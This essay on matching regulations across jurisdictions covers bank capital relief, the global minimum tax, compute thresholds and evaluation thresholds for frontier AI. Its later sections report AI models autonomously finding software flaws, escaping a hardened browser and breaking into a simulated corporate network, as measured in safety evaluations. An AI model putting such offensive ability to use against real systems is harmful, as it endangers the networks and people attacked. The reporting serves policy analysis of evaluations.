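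Some of the relief concerns details. For three years, a trading desk can keep using a model that fails its test, because the test is used only for monitoring. Banks need only two real prices to treat a risk as one they can model, although a risk with so few prices gets more cautious treatment. They can also reduce the main part of the standard formula by 10 per cent.

The most important measure is an overall multiplier for banks whose requirements would otherwise rise. Every three months, such a bank calculates its trading-book capital under the old rules and under the new ones, including the detailed relief. It divides the old figure by the new one and multiplies its new requirement by the result.

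Suppose a bank would need €1 billion of capital under the old rules and €1.25 billion under the new ones. Its multiplier is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.8, which brings its requirement back to €1 billion. Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission adopts delegated regulation amending market risk requirements* (2026) likewise describes the aim as scaling requirements down to their earlier level. Suppose a second bank also needed €1 billion under the old rules but needs only €900 million under the new ones. It would not need the multiplier and would keep the saving. Together the two banks would hold €1.9 billion, €100 million less than before the reform. A standard meant to correct a shortage of capital could therefore reduce total capital until 2030.

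The multiplier is optional, and a bank that stops using it cannot start again. Banks that rely only on the simplest version of the formula cannot use it and get a flat 10 per cent reduction instead.

For a bank that uses the multiplier, the effect on capital is much the same as a postponement. But the start date still matters, because banks then have to run the new calculations, and those using the multiplier must also report their requirements under the old rules, so supervisors will be able to see how much capital the relief removes. Agence Europe's *European Commission submits rules easing capital requirements for investment banks* describes the act as leaving the eventual application of the original standards intact.

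That may be too generous. *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that in May 2026 the Commission was already planning permanent changes to keep EU banks level with American ones. *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that by 3 December the Commission was likely to drop a rebate on the standardised approach from those reforms, while dealers were asking for more credit for holding a diversified range of assets. Some of the easing might therefore outlast 2029.

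Neither Parliament nor the Council appears to have objected to the June act. The European Banking Authority, which coordinates the EU's bank supervisors, described it as still under scrutiny in August (EBA, 2026). In October, *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) referred to the relief as "granted", and even an extended scrutiny period would have ended around 4 December. Bautzer also found that the relief had done little to encourage European banks to use their own models. The concessions expire in three years, which gives banks little reason to build expensive models around them.

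### Why one date held and the other slipped

If Britain dropped out of the October 2027 switch, its own investors and brokers would be among the first to bear the costs of the mismatch. Britain would gain some time to prepare, but its firms would not win business from French ones by settling more slowly. Each side therefore has its own reason to keep the common date, so no penalty is needed.

Bank capital differs from share settlement because each government gains by being no stricter than the others. A bank that can hold less capital against a trade can offer the trade more cheaply, though it has less to absorb losses if something goes wrong. If the EU applied the full rules and the United States did not, some business might move from Paris to New York, and EU banks would complain to officials. Stricter rules mainly prevent bank failures, a benefit that is harder to see and that people in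 other countries share.

The Swiss council's advice shows how different the two cases are. The council told Swiss firms to follow the first mover if the jurisdictions split. If the EU had followed that advice on bank capital, it would have joined Canada and Japan.

A common start would save banks money on capital rules as well. The Commission notes that few banks anywhere have adopted the new trading models, so outside companies have been slow to develop the price data that the models need. A bank that starts early has less data to buy and ends up with higher capital requirements. But this saving depends on other countries also going ahead, and it was not enough to keep the EU or Britain to their dates.

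### For and against waiting

The regulators' defence starts from how easily trading can move abroad. A bank in New York can sell a derivative to a German company about as easily as a bank in Frankfurt can, which is not true of a mortgage or a small-business loan. If strict rules in Europe only moved the trades to less regulated banks abroad, Europe would lose the business without making the financial system safer. The Commission adds that the Basel Committee's members adopted the standards on the premise that everyone would apply them at about the same time and in about the same form. The PRA similarly argues for broadly aligning the trading rules because much of the activity crosses borders.

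Waiting also offered a chance to see the American version of the rules before banks built systems that they might then have had to rebuild. European banks remained subject to the old capital requirements throughout.

One objection to waiting for other jurisdictions is that if they all wait for the slowest, none will start. Maria Luís Albuquerque, the EU's financial services commissioner, insisted when she announced the second delay that "the EU shall not participate in a race-to-the-bottom", but the delay made that harder to believe. It came five months after Britain's, and each postponement gave other governments another example of a major jurisdiction that had not acted. The United States eventually proposed rules weaker than the original standards, so the Europeans did not gain a stricter partner by waiting.

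The June act also shows how matching can weaken a rule as well as delay it. The Commission justified many of its concessions by pointing to similar ones elsewhere, and it was willing to match deviations that were only "extremely likely". Wood (2026), in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*, reports that Bank of Montreal and the Swiss bank UBS, whose countries have already applied the standards, think their regulators could still follow the softer American rules. A concession in one country can thus become an argument for concessions in others, including those that had shown the full rules were workable.

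The defence is stronger for the first postponement than for the relief. In July 2024 the EU knew very little about American plans, and waiting a year might have produced a common start. By June 2026 it had the new US proposal and Britain's final rules. The Commission still argued that major banks outside the EU were highly unlikely to face the new rules at home from January 2027. In effect, it was comparing the EU only with the United States, because in the same document it expected Britain to apply the standardised approach from that year and acknowledged that Canada and Japan had started earlier.

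The Commission set the relief at the maximum three years to give banks certainty, and the act has no provision for ending it early if the United States adopts its own rules. If American banks came under their new rules in 2028, European banks could keep using the multiplier until the end of 2029 unless the EU changed its law again. A clause that lets a regulator soften a rule because competing jurisdictions lack an equivalent could also require the regulator to restore the rule once they have one.

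## The global minimum tax: matching laws with a penalty for staying out

A country can attract business with low corporate taxes, as it can with lax bank capital rules, because multinationals can often choose where to book their profits. Under the global minimum tax, if a country taxes a large multinational's profits at less than 15 per cent, other countries can collect the difference. The company then saves little by booking profits there, and the low-tax country loses revenue it could have collected.

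The global minimum tax is a set of national laws that governments have matched to model rules from the OECD. No treaty requires a country to adopt the rules, so this is synchronisation around a common text, as with the Basel capital standards.

### The common approach

France and Germany proposed a minimum rate in May 2019. Olaf Scholz, then Germany's finance minister, said the EU was prepared to act alone if talks at the OECD failed, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Global minimum corporate tax rate*. The talks took place in the Inclusive Framework, which includes many countries outside the OECD. By 4 November 2021, 137 of its members had agreed to the OECD's *Statement on a Two-Pillar Solution* (2021). The statement set the rate at 15 per cent and applied the tax to groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million.

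The statement gives the rules "the status of a common approach". Members do not have to adopt them, but a member that does must apply them in line with the agreed model. Members also accept that others may apply the rules, in an agreed order, so a government that never adopts the tax has still promised not to object when other countries use it on companies within its borders. The promise is political, and no court enforces it.

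The same statement included a second reform, which would have let countries tax part of the profits of the very largest companies according to where their customers were. Governments planned to do this through a treaty that would take effect in 2023, but it still has not. Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reports that countries have asked the OECD for a plan to continue the work. The minimum tax, which relied on matching domestic laws, has got much further. But this comparison overstates the advantage of synchronisation, because the treaty's changes were harder to agree on. They would have moved taxing rights from some countries to others and abolished digital services taxes that several governments wanted to keep.

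### How a national law qualifies

The OECD published the model rules in December 2021 and a commentary in March 2022. It has since added guidance, which becomes part of the commentary. A government that wants to use the rules writes them into its own law, and the other members then decide whether that law is "qualified".

In the quick first stage, a government certifies that its law follows the model, and other members can question this. If they are satisfied, the OECD adds the law to a public list. EY (2026) calls this process the transitional qualification mechanism and the list the Central Record. Members later carry out a fuller peer review of the law and how the tax authority applies it.

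Qualified status matters because other countries use it to decide whether to collect top-up tax themselves. If a low-tax country has a qualified top-up tax of its own, the others have little or nothing left to collect. Reviewers also look for benefits that cancel the tax. A country might collect the top-up from a company and return the same amount as a special grant, which would follow the model's wording but defeat its purpose. The OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026) adds that a domestic top-up tax keeps its status only if the country applies it consistently and without discriminating between groups.

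### Following the missing 6

Suppose a multinational earns a profit of 100 in a country that taxes it at 9 per cent. The company pays 9 there, which is 6 less than the minimum. The rules give three kinds of country a chance to collect the 6, in this order:

1. The low-tax country can charge it through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If it doesn't, the country where the group's parent company is based can charge the parent.
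3. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can collect the 6 between them, for example by refusing tax deductions to the group's local companies. This is the backstop. Each country's share depends on how many of the group's employees and how much of its physical property are there.

| Who applies the rules | Low-tax country gets | Parent's country gets | Other countries get | Group pays |
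|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| The low-tax country | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| The parent's country, but not the low-tax country | 9 | 6 | 0 | 15 |
| Only other countries where the group operates | 9 | 0 | 6 | 15 |

Once enough other countries have adopted the rules, the group pays 15 whatever the low-tax country does. The low-tax country can no longer offer the group a saving of 6, so it may as well collect the top-up itself, and it can do so without raising taxes on anyone else. Ireland kept its general rate of 12.5 per cent and charges the top-up only to large groups, as *A Global Minimum Tax for Large Firms Only* (2024) points out. The paper estimates that more than €300 billion of multinational profits fall outside the tax's scope.

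In practice the top-up is usually a little under 6, because the rules exempt some of the profit that comes from real activity. The long-run exemption is 5 per cent of the group's local payroll and physical assets. If the group in the example had a payroll of 60 and assets of 40, the exemption would be 5 and the top-up would be 6 per cent of the remaining 95, or 5.7. So a country can still compete a little for factories and staff, but much less for profits booked there only on paper.

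### Who adopted it

The incentive to join depends on large economies going first, and the EU committed many of them at once through a directive adopted in December 2022. The directive required member states to apply the parent-company rule to financial years starting from 31 December 2023, and the backstop a year later. Member states that host very few parent companies of large groups could wait longer. South Korea also passed its law in December 2022, and Japan followed in March 2023. Both laws took effect in 2024, a year later than planned in the 2021 statement.

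By January 2025, 55 jurisdictions had enacted the rules or introduced bills to do so, and ten more had taken concrete steps. The count includes EU members that had to follow the directive, so it overstates how many jurisdictions chose the rules freely. But adoption has continued well beyond Europe. *Indonesia introduces administrative framework for global minimum tax* (Cakra and Nugroho, 2026) covers Indonesia's 2026 rules on registration, filing and enforcement.

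Low-tax countries are the main test of the design, and several are now collecting the top-up tax. The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026) reports that Ireland expects €5 billion from the tax in 2027 and about €3 billion a year in the longer term. Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect windfalls, according to Financial Times reporting excerpted in Speck's *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (2026). Guernsey's treasury lead said that fewer than 10 per cent of multinationals were leaving because of the tax increase.

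These windfalls show that the rules changed what low-tax countries do, but not that companies have stopped shifting profits. They may even mean that the profits have stayed in those countries. Speck quotes the tax scholar Andrew Leahey, who argues that the better measures are whether multinationals pay more tax overall and whether they have less reason to shift profits. John Vella of Oxford University expects the longer-term effects to take a few more years to appear.

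### How the United States won an exemption

The United States joined the 2021 agreement, but Congress never enacted the model rules. The country already had a minimum tax on American companies' foreign profits, dating from 2017. That tax pools profits from different countries, while the OECD rules test each country separately. If an American group earns 100 in a country that taxes it at 9 per cent and 100 in one that taxes it at 25 per cent, its average rate is 17 per cent. There would be no shortfall under a pooled test at 15 per cent, but under the OECD test there would be the same shortfall of 6 as before.

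President Trump disowned the agreement in January 2025. Republicans in Congress then proposed Section 899, known as the "revenge tax", to punish countries that applied the top-up to American groups. The OECD called the proposal a "significant threat", according to International Tax Review's *OECD unveils pillar two safe harbour for highly taxed MNEs*. In June 2025 the G7 governments reached an understanding that American groups would be exempt from the parent-company rule and the backstop, and Congress dropped Section 899. The accounting firm Grant Thornton describes the final deal as an exemption in exchange for dropping the tax.

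In January 2026, the 147 members of the Inclusive Framework agreed the details of the "side-by-side" arrangement (OECD, *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package*). A group qualifies if its parent is in a country whose own taxes meet a minimum level on both domestic and foreign profits. When the arrangement began, the United States was the only country listed as meeting this test. American groups must still pay domestic top-up taxes wherever they operate.

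The exemption weakens the incentive in the worked example. If the group's parent is American and the low-tax country charges no top-up, nobody else can collect the 6 under the OECD rules. The American minimum tax may recover some of it, depending on what the group pays elsewhere. A low-tax country that does charge the 6 now risks losing the group to one that doesn't, whereas before the exemption moving would have saved the group nothing.

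The OECD seems aware of the danger. By 2029 it must complete a review that will examine, among other things, whether profits have risen materially in low-tax countries without a domestic top-up tax. Members have promised to act on any substantial risk the review finds, but have not said how.

The January package also loosened the tax for other groups. They may now count certain tax incentives as tax paid, up to a cap that is usually 5.5 per cent of local payroll or of the depreciation of physical assets, whichever is greater. With a payroll of 60, the group in the example could count an incentive worth 3.3. Its calculated tax rate would rise from 9 to 12.3 per cent, and the shortfall would fall from 6 to 2.7.

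During the negotiations, China, Poland and the Czech Republic objected that they were not eligible for the treatment the United States obtained, according to *G7 France*, a volume on the Évian summit. An OECD official told Bloomberg Tax to expect a "handful" of applications for a narrower exemption covering companies' profits in their home country (*OECD Expects Requests for US-Like Exemption From Global Tax*, 2026). Countries can also apply for the full American treatment in 2027 or 2028.

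Opinions differ on how much of the original design is left. Christians, in *Minimum Tax, Maximum Governance*, expects the lasting result to be a more complex and fragmented system rather than minimum taxes. The Cato Institute, a think tank critical of the OECD's plan, argues that the United States made implicit concessions too, because its July 2025 tax law raised rates on foreign profits and taxed more of them. Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* describes the package as mainly a response to American concerns, with other countries securing the priority of domestic top-up taxes in return. That priority was worth keeping, because in late 2026 the domestic top-ups were still bringing in money, including from American groups. The penalty for not having one, however, had become much weaker.

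### What a backstop for AI rules would be

A similar backstop for frontier AI would deny developers something they need unless they met the common rule. Governments could bar a developer from selling a model in their market or restrict the developer's supply of advanced chips. Excluding the developer from public contracts would be the easiest option to introduce, but it would affect only part of the developer's sales.

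*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed proposal of this kind. It proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify jurisdictions rather than companies. To be certified, a country would need adequate laws and the capacity to enforce them. Participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified places, and could also stop exporting chips to those places. Each country would enforce the standards through its own trade law, so the organisation would not need treaty powers.

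Trager and colleagues also suggest making these trade restrictions a condition of certification. Governments are often reluctant to punish a country that breaks an agreement, because punishment is costly and each would rather someone else did it. Under this condition, a country that kept trading freely with uncertified places could lose its own certification. Enforcement would become the default, and governments would have to cooperate to avoid it. A few large markets could start the scheme, but the paper warns that if one of them left, it might set off a cascade of departures.

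The proposal is modelled on the international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering, not on the minimum tax. It reports that the share of countries complying with the international recommendations on money laundering rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022, but acknowledges that nobody can easily tell whether there is less money laundering. Werfel's *Don't Let the US Sit Out AI's Version of the Olympics* offers a closer comparison with tax, citing the exchange of bank account data between tax authorities as a precedent for AI. The American law behind that system threatened foreign banks with a 30 per cent tax on certain payments from the United States if they did not report their American customers.

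These proposals lack a rule for which government may act first, and could borrow one from the minimum tax. Suppose the common rule required an independent audit of each frontier model. The developer's home country would have the first right to supervise the audit. If it declined, the countries where the developer sold the model could require the audit. This would give the home government a reason to adopt the rule, because otherwise foreign officials would be asking for its developer's secrets. Trager and colleagues expect leading AI states to want to supervise their own companies for much the same reason.

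### Where AI differs from tax

A tax authority can calculate the missing 6 from a company's accounts, but a regulator has no similar way to calculate how much safety an AI model lacks. Two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous at all. An AI backstop would therefore work best for duties that an official can verify, such as undergoing an audit or reporting an incident. If the audits were poor, the backstop could spread those duties widely without making models much safer.

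A country that applies the tax backstop also collects money, whereas enforcing AI rules would usually harm the country that does it. If a country bans a frontier model, its own companies and researchers lose access to it, which British ministers already fear might happen if they legislate alone. Small markets would find it especially hard to make the threat of a ban credible. Restricting chip sales harms the buyer more than the seller, but only the few countries in the chip supply chain can do it.

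Evasion would also be harder to detect. Tax authorities know where a multinational has subsidiaries, but a customs officer cannot see which model helped to design a car or write its software. Trager and colleagues accept that export controls would have to evolve to deal with software. A ban on sales would also do little about a model that its developer used only internally or released for anyone to download. And a government can collect an unpaid tax bill two years late, but penalising a developer after a catastrophe would not undo the harm.

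The American exemption is probably the most serious warning, because a backstop for AI meant to bring in reluctant countries would be weakest against the one whose participation matters most. The United States could threaten retaliation over the tax because so many foreign companies and investors depend on its market. It would have even more leverage in AI, since American companies make the strongest public models and design most of the advanced chips.

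Even so, the United States won relief only from top-ups that countries charge on profits earned outside their borders. The top-up that each country charges on profits earned within its borders still applies. The nearest equivalent in AI is a rule covering every model sold in a country's market, wherever the developer is based. Washington might resist that as well, but it would have to argue that American developers should be exempt from rules that local developers must obey.

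## Which models are covered, and which test results require action

A duty to audit a model or report an accident needs a rule for which models it covers. The frontier AI laws all use a threshold for training compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The American state laws and South Korea's decree use 10<sup>26</sup>, ten times as much.

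Governments have copied these figures from one another without much trouble, but they have barely started on evaluation thresholds, the test results that require a developer to take action on a model. This is harder because officials do not yet agree on how to measure a model's danger, whereas they can count the computing operations used to train it.

### Where the two figures came from

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold and required developers to report to the federal government on models above it. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, used the same threshold and added a cost test. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would have covered models above 10<sup>26</sup> whose training cost more than $100 million. SB 53 kept the threshold but dropped the cost test, and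 New York and Illinois copied the threshold from SB 53. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, also traces the American thresholds to Biden's order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the threshold is still in use.

A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 explains that the 10<sup>26</sup> figure limits the bill to well-resourced companies, which spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. This justifies a high threshold, but not 10<sup>26</sup> in particular. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says only that the figure has "emerged as a standard", which is probably the main reason for using it.

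The EU's negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, weeks after Biden's order, so they could have matched the American figure, but they set a lower one. The choice made a practical difference at the time. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, then the leading model, at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, above the EU's threshold and well below the American one.

South Korea's draft decree for its AI Basic Act sets the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>, although some accounts say that the Act uses the EU's figure. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a press release from November of that year, cites "overseas regulatory trends (such as the U.S. 10 to the 26th power standard)" as the reason. An attachment lists the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> next to California's 10<sup>26</sup>, so officials knew both figures and deliberately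 matched the American one. In December, the ministry decided to finalise the decree largely as drafted, according to *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025).

It is less clear which American rule South Korea matched. The ministry's drafts of 8 September 2025 already used 10<sup>26</sup>, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, and Newsom did not sign SB 53 until three weeks later. The only American rule with that figure to have taken effect by then was Biden's order, which had been revoked almost eight months earlier. South Korea seems to have copied that revoked order, although by November it could cite SB 53 instead.

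South Korea also added conditions. Andrew Eichen, writing for IAPP, explains that a model falls under the safety duties only if it meets all three of these tests:

- its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations;
- it represents state-of-the-art technology;
- it could have widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights.

South Korea's law therefore covers fewer models than California's, and a model can leave its scope as it ages. A model that crossed the threshold in 2026 might no longer be state of the art in 2028. Its developer would then have no duties under these South Korean rules but would still have duties in California.

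Eichen, CSIS and the English version of the ministry's press release all describe the unit as operations "per second", which measures speed, but the laws count the total number of operations. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, does about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so a computer that did 10<sup>26</sup> a second would need around 100 billion of them.

### Calculating which laws apply

A developer can estimate the total before training starts, using a common approximation:

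training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, for a total of about six.

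Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>), or 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, floating-point operations. The EU would presume that this model poses systemic risk, but it falls below the threshold in California, New York, Illinois and South Korea.

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × (2 × 10<sup>13</sup>), or 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, floating-point operations. This is above both thresholds, but South Korea's rule applies only if the model also meets its other two conditions.

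A model's advertised size can be misleading because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. If the trillion-parameter model used 100 billion at a time, its total would be 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, just above the EU's threshold and far below the others.

How a law counts operations can matter as much as the threshold it sets. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as well as the original run. Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model used another 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on reinforcement learning. The total would be 1.06 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and California's law would apply. A government that copied the threshold but counted only the original run would not cover this model. South Korea's draft guidelines, as Baker Botts describes them, accept a theoretical estimate,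 an empirical or statistical estimate, or hardware logs. For a model close to the threshold, these methods could give different results.

### How each figure can change

| Rule | Threshold | Other ways in or out | Who can change the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10<sup>25</sup> | The Commission can designate smaller models; a developer can contest the presumption | The Commission, by delegated act |
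| US order of 2023 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | None for general-purpose models | Nobody, since Trump revoked it |
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | Full duties only above the revenue test | Each state's legislature |
| South Korea | 10<sup>26</sup> or more | State-of-the-art and impact conditions | The government, by amending its decree |

The European Commission can change its criteria fastest. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) says it can update the threshold and add new benchmarks without a full vote of Parliament. South Korea's government can also change its criteria without its legislature. According to Chambers' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act*, the draft decree also let the science minister set further criteria by public notice, so the ministry could adjust the scope without changing the numerical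 threshold.

California twice considered letting officials decide which models its law would cover. SB 1047 would have let a new Frontier Model Division set the figure from 2027, and an earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the law's scope. The final law leaves the decision with the Legislature, which makes the American figure more stable but harder to keep the same across three states.

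### Why a fixed figure loses its meaning

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates of the rate, which range from a 3-fold to a 60-fold reduction each year. An ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take 10<sup>25</sup> in about two years at the slowest rate, or in about seven months at the fastest. A developer could then build a model as capable as today's frontier models while staying well below the American threshold.

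Developers can also start from an existing model. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and distillation can produce a comparable model for much less than the original cost. SB 53 counts fine-tuning towards its compute threshold, but an extra 1 per cent will seldom push a model over it.

A model can often solve a harder problem if it uses more computation when answering, either by reasoning for longer or by making many attempts and keeping the best. In an example from *Beyond Training* (2026), an ability that needs 10<sup>26</sup> training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10<sup>24</sup> in a model that works longer on each answer. The paper finds that neither the EU's rule nor the revoked American order accounted for this. SB 53's definition does not account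 for it either.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a measure that is a weighted sum of the logarithms of training computation and computation at use. With equal weights, a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations that used 10<sup>16</sup> on each answer would score the same as one trained with 10<sup>26</sup> that used 10<sup>14</sup>. The paper calls the measure imperfect. Customers also often choose how long a model works on a task, so a developer could not know before release whether a law based on the measure applied.

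Experts disagree about whether the thresholds should rise or fall. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* expects 10<sup>26</sup> to rise over time so that it keeps covering only a few frontier systems. *The Closing Window* argues that a threshold must fall once developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model below it. Both positions make sense, because a law meant to cover only the largest projects needs a rising threshold, while a law meant to cover every model above some level of danger needs a falling one. Two governments with different aims could therefore start from the same number and later diverge without either making a mistake.

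Proposals for international agreements already show this spread. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, only four of which give figures. One proposal would forbid training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and two others above 10<sup>27</sup>, a thousandfold difference.

*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, proposes scrapping the compute threshold. ITIF argues that computation does not reliably predict risk, and that a level suited to language models might miss powerful vision models. It wants South Korea's AI Safety Research Institute to test models after companies have deployed them. Testing at that stage would catch problems that appear only in real use, but it would be too late for a model that can help to build a weapon. Everyone can apply a compute threshold before training begins. It works best as a filter for deciding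 which developers must test their models, and the tests then have to show what the models can do.

### Laws that leave the test to the developer

Under SB 53, each large developer sets evaluation thresholds in its own framework. The law allows for several tiers of threshold, but the developer chooses the tests, scores and responses. According to a legislative analysis reposted from the California Assembly (2025), the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose.

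The safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice goes further by specifying four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each one, the developer must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model has not yet reached, and say in advance how much risk it would accept. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it before going ahead. But the Code contains no common score, so two signatories could set their top tiers at quite different levels and both comply.

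South Korea regulates how companies assess risks, but here too the company decides what result is good enough. Eichen explains that a group independent of the development, business and marketing teams must assess the risks, then reassess them after the company adds safeguards.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is an example of a threshold set by a company. A model reaches its "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-protected real systems without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

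OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that its Astra model was the first to reach this level. The evidence included a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those problems in training, so it built a new set from 20 recent flaws. During this test, Astra also found two previously unknown flaws. Human experts also watched it break out of a hardened web browser and take full control of a hardened operating system.

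The designation did not stop Astra's release. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development, trained it to refuse more harmful requests, added monitoring, and at first limited its advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. These measures were substantial, and no law required them. But OpenAI also wrote the threshold, judged that Astra had crossed it, and decided that its own safeguards were sufficient.

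### What governments would have to match

A shared evaluation threshold would have at least five parts.

1. **The capability.** "Dangerous at hacking" is too vague. Finding an unknown flaw in a browser and moving unnoticed through a company's network are different skills.
2. **The test.** Two tests of one capability can disagree. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a security firm that evaluates models, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of its Hard challenges and none of its Elite ones. The same model beat the hardest network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built.
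3. **The effort.** A model does better with more time, more attempts and better tools. On its hacking puzzles, the AI Security Institute allows models up to 2.5 million tokens at the easier levels and 50 million at the harder ones. A government with a smaller budget might record a failure where another saw a success.
4. **The score.** A model that succeeds in one attempt out of five sounds unreliable. But if the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has an 89 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>).
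5. **The consequence.** The same result could oblige a developer to publish it, tell an official, add safeguards or hold back the model.

Governments could match only some of these, but a common score means little unless the test and the effort put into it are also the same. If one government gives a model an hour and another gives it a week, "solves half the tasks" is a different threshold in each country.

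### The December test result

On 1 December 2026 the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which covers tests of two OpenAI models on its hardest simulated company network to date. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy was meant to be much harder. Its designers followed good security practice and did not deliberately add a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute worked on it for five months with the security firm SpecterOps.

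| Part of a threshold | Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| Capability | Breaking into a well-secured company network without human help |
| Test | A simulated network with no planted route in and no active defenders |
| Effort | Safeguards off; GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 |
| Score | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 out of 12; GPT-6 Astra 11 out of 11 completed runs; the older GPT-5.6 Sol none |
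| Consequence | None set in advance |

The result has limits. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave the model a head start and that nobody was watching the network for intruders. Ordinary customers also get the model with its safeguards on. Still, a jump from no successes to 12 out of 12 is hard to explain by the setup alone. Constantin reports that the institute thinks the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models.

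Suppose that both models took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. California's SB 53 would then require OpenAI to follow its own framework and to state, in the risk summary it publishes with a new model, how far outsiders were involved. Constantin dates the institute's work on GPT-6.2 Astra to 10–13 November, before the model's release, so the test could have counted as outside involvement. The result is plainly relevant because the law includes autonomous cyberattacks among the routes to catastrophe. But SB 53 would not require OpenAI to hold back the model, and a break-in on a simulated network that harms nobody is not a reportable incident. New York will require much the same from January, and Illinois will do so once its framework duties start a year later.

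In the EU, a developer that had signed the Code would have to compare the result with its own tiers for cyberattacks and decide whether the risk was acceptable. If the Commission disagreed, it could require the developer under the AI Act to add safeguards, or to restrict or withdraw the model. That power makes the EU's regime much stronger than California's, although the Commission would have to make its case without an agreed score.

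South Korea might receive a document as a result. Eichen writes that developers who discover new risks must send the ministry further material within a month. But OpenAI could reply that the risk was not new, because it had rated Astra "Critical" three months earlier.

Britain's own institute produced the finding, but Britain has no frontier AI law and cannot require anything of OpenAI. The government therefore addressed its response to the possible victims of such attacks. Its cybersecurity agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* and, according to Constantin, told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

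### Testing before release in the United States

The American government has no binding test either. CSIS recounts that the White House considered a compulsory pre-release review in 2026 because of Mythos's skill at finding software flaws. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, spoke of releasing models only "after they've been proven safe". June's executive order instead created a voluntary framework, under which participating companies give the government access to their models before release.

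The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of the British institute, also signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic. The government can therefore see most leading American models early. CSIS's account does not mention any test result that would require a company to wait.

The US government can act without a threshold. CSIS reports that on 12 June the government used export controls to block people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and a related Anthropic model, Fable. A government that relies on such orders can respond quickly to a surprise, but developers cannot tell in advance what will trigger an order, and other countries have no rule to copy.

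### What joint testing has found

National institutes have tested models together since 2024. Before OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December of that year, the American and British institutes both tested its hacking skills, each using its own set of challenges. o1 solved 45 per cent of the 40 American challenges, against 35 per cent for the best comparison model. It solved 36 per cent of the British challenges at "apprentice" level, against 46 per cent for the best comparison model. If both countries had required action whenever a model beat the previous best, o1 would have required action in America but not in Britain.

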